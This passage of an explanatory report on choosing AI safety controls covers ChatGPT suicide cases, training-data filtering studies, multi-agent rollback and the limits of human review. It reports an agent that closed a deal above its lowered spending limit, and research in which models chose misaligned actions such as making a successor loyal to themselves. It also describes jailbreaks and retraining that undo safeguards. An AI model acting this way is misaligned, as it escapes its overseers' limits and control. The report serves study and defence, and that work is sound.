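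In November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy that ChatGPT had not caused and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Both sides' numbers can be true, because a chatbot can give the right referral a hundred times and the wrong answer on other occasions. A count of referrals also doesn't show whether the user followed any of them.

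The courts have not settled the matter. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including Raine's, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The number had reached 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

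OpenAI has measured the weakness in long conversations, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on who wins. In October 2025 the company published a test of conversations up to 40 turns long. Morrin reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as earlier messages accumulated, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI had introduced the August version as an improvement, with over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, since a model can be better on average and still get worse as a conversation goes on.

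Even 40 turns is short compared with the Raine case, in which Morrin counts more than 3,000 messages about Raine's mental health and suicidal thoughts. Many tests of this kind use about five turns because longer ones cost more and are harder to annotate. Morrin wants researchers to score the whole course of a conversation and to calibrate short tests against long, realistic ones. He also warns that researchers can't reliably judge a person's state of mind from a transcript, since two people can write similar things while one is in far more danger.

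### The May 2026 change

Long use creates two problems. Within one conversation, a request that looks harmless by itself may mean something different given what the user wrote an hour earlier. Across conversations, the warning sign may be in an earlier chat, which the model would not normally take into account. OpenAI announced changes aimed at both problems in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026).

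For the first problem, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of danger when interpreting a later request. For the second, it introduced *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes on earlier statements by the user that bear on a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then calm the conversation down, withhold details or suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and does not use them to personalise ordinary answers. For now, they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

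OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that it wrote to imitate high-risk situations, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. Within long conversations, that rate improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

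These are relative figures, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, which would leave the model failing in seven cases out of ten, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave it failing in one out of ten. The gains do limit how high the earlier rates could have been, because no rate can exceed 100%. If the safe-response rate was *p* before the change and grew by a proportion *g*, then *p*(1 + *g*) ≤ 1, so *p* ≤ 1/(1 + *g*).

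| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible rate before | Rate after, if it was 40% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 46% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% | 56% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% | 61% |

On this reading, ChatGPT had failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm tests before the change. These tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in everyday use could be far lower. The reading is the natural one, but it is an assumption. If OpenAI meant percentage points, ChatGPT had given the intended response in at most 50% of the tests before the change. If it meant that unsafe responses fell by half, the earlier rate of intended responses could have been much higher, with failures falling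 from 2% to 1%, for example.

The 16% gain for harm to others may be small because the model already handled most of those conversations well, or because the training helped less. An assessor could tell which only from the absolute rates. To judge the remaining risk, the assessor needs the share of conversations in which the model still fails, along with the length and language of the test conversations.

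OpenAI also evaluated the summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that the summaries don't make ordinary answers worse.

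The change probably made ChatGPT safer for people who use it over a long time, but how far the benefit extends depends on the setting. OpenAI could deliver the update to its users because it runs the service. It could not do the same for copies of an open-weight model that others run. The announcement concerns ChatGPT, so a pharmacy that rents a model from OpenAI for its own chatbot should ask whether it gets the summaries too, and assume it doesn't until it has an answer.

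### Young users

A team is most tempted to record only a safeguard under "Users and their vulnerabilities." In August 2025 OpenAI said it applied additional protections when it knew that a user was under 18. Such a protection depends on knowing the user's age, so the record should state next to it how the system learns a user's age and what it does when it can't.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 empirical studies of people under 18 and AI, at home, at school, in care and in public services. For each risk, it recorded whether anyone had proposed, built or evaluated a countermeasure. For most risks, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a classifier's accuracy, instead of whether the countermeasures reduced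 harm to children.

Based on earlier tests of working products, the review concludes that the existence of a safeguard is little evidence that it protects young people. In one test, the best of several moderation systems missed about a third of the risky exchanges between young people and generative AI. In another, companion chatbots, which people use for company and friendship, responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to support in only 10%.

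The conclusion is sound, but the review's count of evaluations may understate the evidence for some safeguards. Of the 100 studies, 71 came from a single conference on human-computer interaction, and the search did not cover medical journals or companies' internal tests. A deployer can ask the supplier for evidence the review missed. If the supplier has only an accuracy score, the deployer should record that, because a filter that recognises 95% of messages about self-harm protects a 14-year-old only if the system then responds in a useful way.

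### Three tiers of governance

AI systems increasingly deal with another company's or a customer's AI agent instead of a person, and this changes who can intervene. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sorts deployments into three tiers according to the rules that bind every agent involved. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs all the agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under rules they have agreed to or that a platform sets. In an *open environment*, agents interact with agents they don't know, and there is no common authority.

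With rollback, the software saves the agents' state at intervals during a long task, and if something goes wrong, the organisation returns them to the last good state. Suppose the pharmacy's stock management agent orders a hundred times as much paracetamol as the pharmacy needs.

| Tier | Where the order goes | Can the pharmacy undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | To the pharmacy's own warehouse agent | Yes, it restores both agents and cancels the transfer |
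| Federated governance | To a wholesaler's agent on a shared marketplace | Only if the wholesaler agrees or the marketplace's rules allow it, for example through a cooling-off period |
| Open environment | To an unknown seller's agent on the internet | No, it can reset only its own agent |

Reid and colleagues give a similar example for the federated tier. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Staff could reverse the transaction if it were inside one company, but here the seller has a binding agreement, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

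In an open environment there may be nobody to complain to. A rollback would have to cover platforms and registries run by different operators, and Reid and colleagues found no organization that had brought those operators together to arrange one. Even identifying the other party can be difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could confirm only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

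The framework draws on published research and conversations with Australian companies, and its account of open environments is partly speculative. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed at scale agents taking over the infrastructure they depend on. The point about rollback follows from who controls which records, so it doesn't depend on such evidence.

A deployment can change tier without its owner noticing. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation chooses to enter the federated or open tier, but they also warn that a customer can bring her own agent. For example, a pharmacy may believe it runs a single chatbot for human visitors. Once a customer sends an AI browser to ask the questions, the system includes an agent the pharmacy doesn't govern. If the pharmacy knows nothing about that customer, it is already in an open environment.

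The entry for users should therefore include software that acts for people. Reid and colleagues suggest that businesses in this position keep the agent's job narrow and limit the actions it can take. The pharmacy could let anyone ask about medicines but require customers to log in and accept its terms before the chatbot changes an order. If the pharmacy can rely on those customers to follow the terms, their requests fall under federated governance, and it knows whom to contact when an order goes wrong.

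## Choosing a control that acts on the stated risk

Once the team has written down the risk and the setting, it can compare possible controls. For each control, the team should identify which link in the chain of events it acts on, how it acts there, and what must be true for it to work. The table shows this for some of the pharmacy's options.

| Candidate | Link it acts on | How it acts | What must be true |
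|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks about other medicines | The customer leaves out the cold remedy | Adds the missing fact to the chat | She answers fully, and the model uses her answer |
| Answer check against a medicines database | A wrong answer reaches her | Blocks the answer | The chat names both medicines, and the database lists their brand names |
| Notice telling customers to ask a pharmacist | She trusts the answer | Gives her a reason to check | She reads it before taking the tablets and can reach a pharmacist |
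| Overnight check and phone call | She keeps taking double doses | Shortens the overdose | Staff work the next day, and the pharmacy has her number |
| Filter for insults and obscenity | None | | |

Most mistakes show up in the last column. Anyone who visits the website can use the chatbot, so the pharmacy has no phone number for many of the people it advises. The overnight check can protect only customers who have logged in, even though it looked sound on the bow-tie diagram.

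A condition is useful only if someone could find out that it is false. "A pharmacist reads the log by nine the next morning" meets this standard, unlike "staff stay vigilant". If the control relies on a reviewer, the conditions should include that the reviewer can recognise the error.

Asking how a control acts helps identify controls that only produce information. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation. It therefore reduces risk only if its signals reliably lead to a timely response. The complaint in the Raine case describes 377 flagged messages and no intervention. The entry for a monitor should therefore name who acts on an alarm and what they do.

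The team can drop any candidate that doesn't act on any link or whose conditions don't hold in the setting. Several usually remain, and safety engineers have a standard way of ranking them.

### The order of preference

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as probability combined with severity, says designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for users only for the risks that remain. The EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems. Ziosi and colleagues explain that inherent safety comes first because properties built into a product tend to stay effective, whereas even a good guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions.

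At the pharmacy, safe design could mean that the model never answers questions about combining medicines. Instead, the customer would choose two products from a list and see an answer a pharmacist wrote in advance. The program that checks the model's answers is a guard, and a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is information for users. The notice costs almost nothing, but a customer with a fever at midnight may not read it.

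One reason the order fits AI models badly is that the hazard and the benefit often come from the same ability. A manufacturer can round off a table's sharp corners without making the table worse, but a model's ability to explain how viruses spread is useful to both doctors and attackers.

It is also hard to tell which step some measures belong to. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests resembles safe design because it changes the model itself, but users can often get around the refusals with clever prompts, and anyone who has the weights can remove them with a little more training. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues note that *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a harmful ability, suppresses the ability in most situations but that attackers can bring it back. By the Guide's reasoning, such measures behave more like guards.

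Finally, the order assumes that designers can predict which measures will be most effective. For AI models, whether they can depends on what they want to remove, as the research on training data shows.

The order still works well for the parts of a system that the deployer designs. An AI agent without permission to send payments can't send any, whatever its prompt contains, so removing the permission is better than training the agent to be careful with money. For changes to the model itself, the team should ask for evidence of how long the effect lasts and not assume that a measure is strong because it was applied early in development.

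### Filtering training data for dangerous knowledge

Filtering the training data is the closest thing to safe design inside a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on knowledge related to biological weapons, mainly with open-weight models in mind.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from specialised biology papers. The strict filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. A milder filter sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which approved some of them, so only about 5% of that phase's data was discarded. The classifier used less than 1% of the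 computing power used for training.

The test was a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no noticeable loss.

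The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. One safeguard used for comparison, *circuit breaking*, is applied after the main training and disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled it, but had no such effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

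The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a short attack can probably run a longer one. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a greater obstacle, since the biology and other datasets behind their test cost more than $200,000 to make. The conditions for relying on the filter should therefore include that the attacker can't easily collect such text, which is probably true of an amateur but not of a government laboratory.

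Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, so the two controls complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

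A deployment with web search may therefore lose much of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan. A company that hosts its own model could use the same limitation to its advantage by giving vetted researchers a database of the removed material and withholding it from everyone else.

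These were small models without chat training, and the test measured knowledge related to weapons work, not the ability to make a weapon. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide some evidence on what happens as models grow. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed it from models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the training data. On medical text, the largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective with size, but today's leading models are far larger than any of these.

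Filtering's advantage over other safeguards varies considerably. To restore the medical ability of their largest model, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as resistant as the methods they compared it with. The studies used different subjects, models and measures, so a team cannot assume in a safety case that any of these ratios will hold for its own model.

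The same control would be a serious mismatch for the pharmacy. The pharmacy's risk is a wrong answer about medicines, and a model without medical knowledge gives more wrong answers. One of the filtered models in Rathi and Radford's study wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Filtering out medical knowledge would protect against someone who wants to misuse it, but the pharmacy's customers need the model to have it.

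### Filtering for toxicity and bad behaviour

Developers also filter training data to make models less abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that filtering can make abuse harder to correct later. They trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web pages and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%.

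They then tried several ways to make a model less toxic, including a prompt instruction to be respectful, further training on good answers, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) on prompts about demographic groups.

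| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. It was less toxic under every correction, by margins ranging from under two points to about twenty. Strong steering produced the best score but made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. It did less damage to the model's general ability and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering.

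Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some directions overlap. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, they define its *entanglement* as

> *E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j ≠ i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|.

An entanglement of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. In a tiny model built for the purpose, a rare pattern's entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. If the same happens with toxicity, a model that has seen little abuse stores it in a direction that overlaps with other concepts, and steering away from abuse damages those too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity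 of the model trained on 4chan.

The right choice therefore depends on whether the developer will correct the model after the main training. Removing toxic text from the training data reduces abusive output if the model will be used without correction, but a developer who plans to correct it may do better to leave some in. The best amount is uncertain. The benefit under steering shrank once toxic text passed 10% of the data, and the best share may be quite different for a large model.

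Adding good examples to training data may work better than removing bad ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that AI models learn *misaligned* behaviour, in which they pursue goals their developers did not intend, partly from stories and articles about AI systems that behave this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different data and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself.

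The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, about 9% of the main training data, lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping all the data and adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, equal to about 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 9%. The researchers based these documents on one set of scenarios and also tested the models on a second set. There the rates were 40% for unfiltered data, 22% after filtering and 6% with the added documents, so the improvement extended beyond the scenarios used to write the documents.

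Much of the difference remained after later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The models with added examples scored two to four percentage points lower on general ability tests. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real system, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in practice.

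### Does filtering remove knowledge but not tendencies?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked in biology but not for toxicity. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. A tendency, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, doesn't require precise facts, so the model can pick it up from ordinary text. Examples of bad behaviour may even help it learn what to avoid.

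Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without medical training can easily learn to refuse medical questions because it only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, while recognising abuse is harder because abusive posts consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. Their tests fit this explanation. The token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the internal activity of filtered models did not reliably show whether a medical text was about neurology or infectious disease. The filtering method also matters, since the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

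The explanation is plausible but poorly tested. O'Brien and colleagues call it speculation, and the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in much more than what they removed. The toxicity experiments used a smaller model, a different way of changing the data and different measures of success. None of these studies ran the obvious test, which is to remove a body of knowledge from one model and a tendency from an otherwise identical one, then attack both models in the same way.

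The results on misaligned behaviour also count against a strict version of it, because filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by about a third, and a preference for misaligned actions is a tendency. Filtering may work when the unwanted trait depends on text that a filter can find and that the remaining data can't replace, which would reconcile the findings. Descriptions of AI systems seizing power are fairly easy to find, whereas rudeness appears throughout the data. This is also a guess, but a developer can check whether a trait meets these conditions before paying for a new training run.

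For now, filtering is a reasonable choice against the misuse of specialised knowledge, especially in open-weight models. A team that relies on it should ask the developer which material was removed and how the model performs when someone supplies that material. For unwanted tendencies, the team should ask how the finished model behaves and give little weight to the developer's claim to have cleaned the data.

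### Catalogues and expert opinion

A team that needs more candidate controls can consult the MIT AI Risk Initiative's catalogue. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts 831 controls from 13 documents into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. The categories contain 23 subcategories, such as data governance and monitoring after deployment.

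This arrangement helps a manager see which department would do the work, but it doesn't show which control acts on which risk. The researchers tried grouping the controls by risk, among other approaches, before settling on categories based on the stages of a system's life and on whether a control is technical or organisational. Grouping by risk was difficult because many of the source documents didn't state which risk a control was for. The MIT AI Risk Initiative considers this a problem and calls for a map from risks to controls. It describes *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, which links its measures to sources of risk, as a promising start.

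The two largest subcategories, testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125), make up 30% of the database. Many of these entries help an organisation find or assess a problem, but someone still has to choose a control that fixes it. A company could adopt dozens of measures from the database and still have nothing that stops a wrong answer from reaching a customer.

When measurements are scarce, people may turn to expert surveys to rank controls. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. The experts rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. For six of the most popular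 measures, the table shows the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed that the measure would be effective, across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% | 33 points |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development | 51% | 78% | 27 points |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62% | 87% | 25 points |
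| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% | 21 points |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% | 9 points |

The differences between risks are more useful than the ranking. Support for filtering depended heavily on the risk, and the experts' comments suggest why. Many thought a filter could recognise instructions for a weapon or malicious code but doubted it could recognise bias or a threat to democracy. Support for protecting whistleblowers varied little, which makes sense because whistleblowers can report almost any kind of problem.

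Uuk and colleagues chose eight priority measures partly by how strongly experts agreed across all four areas. This method favours measures that help a little with everything over a control that works very well against one risk but not against the others, even though that control may be exactly what a team with that one risk needs. In comments on less popular measures, several experts thought that checking customers' identities could reduce deliberate misuse by less sophisticated attackers but would do little about bias. They considered emergency drills more useful for fast-moving attacks than for slow political effects.

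These are opinions from 2024 about the models of that time. Only a quarter of the experts the researchers approached completed the survey, and just 8% of those worked in industry. The researchers also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those are the conditions most likely to fail in practice. Some participants said they would have preferred scenarios that matched each measure with a specific threat.

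Where experiments exist, they should carry more weight than opinion, as the comments on data curation show. Several experts considered curation a basic step against bias and discrimination, while views on other risks were more mixed. The later experiments give stronger support for filtering specialised knowledge than for filtering toxic text. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because toxicity is not the same as bias, but a team should want better evidence before relying on clean data to make a model fair.

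### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced several measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three of them address different concerns, so the questions about link, action and conditions need a separate answer for each.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei linked the pause to better filters against misuse. The pause is meant to keep outsiders from getting access to a more capable model, and it works only if they have no other way to get one. It does nothing about the models that customers already use, or about what Anthropic's own staff and systems do with an unreleased model.

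Under a separate rule for that internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, calls the rule a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. The wait slows each round of development by up to two weeks. It could also give staff time to find a dangerous flaw before the model influences the next one, but only if they test for such flaws during the wait and the company acts on what they find.

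Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights better, and that he moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Better security addresses the risk of theft, while better alignment addresses harmful behaviour by the model itself. The delay helps with these risks only through the work that people do in the meantime.

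The delay may do little to address another concern, that governments need more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. It applies to one company, and other developers can keep training their models in the meantime.

Six weeks of work could still make the weights much harder to steal. Faisal reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. To judge that progress, an assessor would need to know what Anthropic changed in those weeks and whether people hired to break in found it harder in January than in November.

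## Deciding which errors human review can catch

A pharmacist appears in several of the pharmacy's controls, and it would be easy to write "a pharmacist reviews the answers" next to every other risk in the register. Companies and regulators often prescribe human review in this way, as a remedy for anything an AI system might get wrong. Whether it works depends on the error. A reviewer needs:

- information the AI lacks, or a way to check its answer that doesn't depend on the AI
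- enough time for each case
- the authority to overrule the system, and an employer who accepts it when she does
- errors that she can recognise when they are in front of her

The table applies these conditions to a pharmacist who reads each of the chatbot's answers before it goes out.

| Error | Can she catch it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot approves two medicines that both contain paracetamol | Yes, if she has time to check the ingredients |
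| The customer never mentioned the cold remedy | Only if she can write back and ask |
| The chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish than in English | She can catch single mistakes if she reads Spanish, but not the overall difference |
| An employee reads a neighbour's chats | No, because nothing is wrong with the answer |

### Two hiring experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay. The "generic" models took gender and nationality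 into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in the two countries. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair AI, and a third saw grades from a generic one. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

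Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often.

The generic AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and this effect is clearer than the one on gender. The detailed analysis in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives a more cautious account of gender, in which the generic AI mainly reduced the existing preference for women and a bias against women appeared among male participants.

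Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed *algorithm aversion*, because they so often ignored the AI. This is the opposite of *automation bias*, a common explanation for such results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. A reviewer who catches errors overrules a bad system more often than a good one, but these professionals overruled both at the same rate, so they were not correcting the AI when they ignored it.

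The payment scheme may have made correction less likely. The generic AI predicted performance better, so a lender who followed it would have got back about 120 units for every 100 lent, compared with 115 for the fair AI and about 110 for lenders' actual choices. The experiment in effect rewarded people for discriminating, much as an employer does by judging recruiters only on how well their hires perform. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

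*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice much more closely. It analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the scenario. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person, so every remaining selection included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

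The researchers matched the qualified résumés for quality and simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could set the bias themselves. They based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Share of AI recommendations that favoured White candidates | Share of participants' choices that favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
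| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. People resisted somewhat only when the bias was extreme, and even then about nine in ten choices matched the AI's recommendations. Distrusting the AI gave limited protection. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates.

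The effect weakened when participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links, say, a racial group with high status. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

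The participants probably could not have caught the bias. All the recommended candidates were qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong, and the bias showed only in the pattern across recommendations. If an AI favours White candidates in 16 of 20 equally balanced cases, that is good evidence of bias, because an unbiased system would have less than a 1% chance of favouring them 16 or more times. A recruiter who sees only one vacancy cannot make that comparison. The control for this risk is to have someone compare outcomes across many decisions, which does not require reading résumés.

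The American participants followed the AI more readily than the European professionals did, probably because they had less other information to go on. They had to choose between equally good candidates in a few minutes, so the recommendation was an easy way to decide. The European professionals had preferences of their own and saw applicants who differed in age, income and education. The bias affected the final decisions in both experiments.

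### When doctors catch the AI's errors

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis can look at the scan, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, and any mistake is in the case before her. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a bare answer, an answer with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

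When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw the bare answer followed it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether any accompanying explanation was correct. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the AI in 30% of cases, but those who saw a ranked list of diagnoses gave the AI's wrong first choice in 63% to 80%. The list may have made it seem that someone had already considered the alternatives.

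The comparison rests on few errors, so some of the difference could come from the cases themselves. The AI was wrong on five of the 20 cases with the bare answer, four with the step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list. The step-by-step format also had the highest overall accuracy, 12 percentage points above that of radiologists without AI. A team can therefore get very different reviews from equally qualified people by changing what the screen shows.

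Doctors who have learned to trust a system do much worse when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

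*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a language model used by clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses, 7.8% of those they examined. The clinicians did not act on the harmful advice in 48 of these cases, but they adopted part of it in 42 and all of it in 25. If an assessor had listed "a clinician checks every recommendation" as a control, that control would have failed at least partly in more than half of these cases.

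Without a comparison group, figures like these can make a reviewer look better or worse than she is, because a doctor may reach the AI's wrong diagnosis unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw an incorrect AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for physicians from whom the suggestion was hidden. The AI may account for the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. Most of the matching errors would probably have happened anyway, on cases that were hard for both the physicians and the AI.

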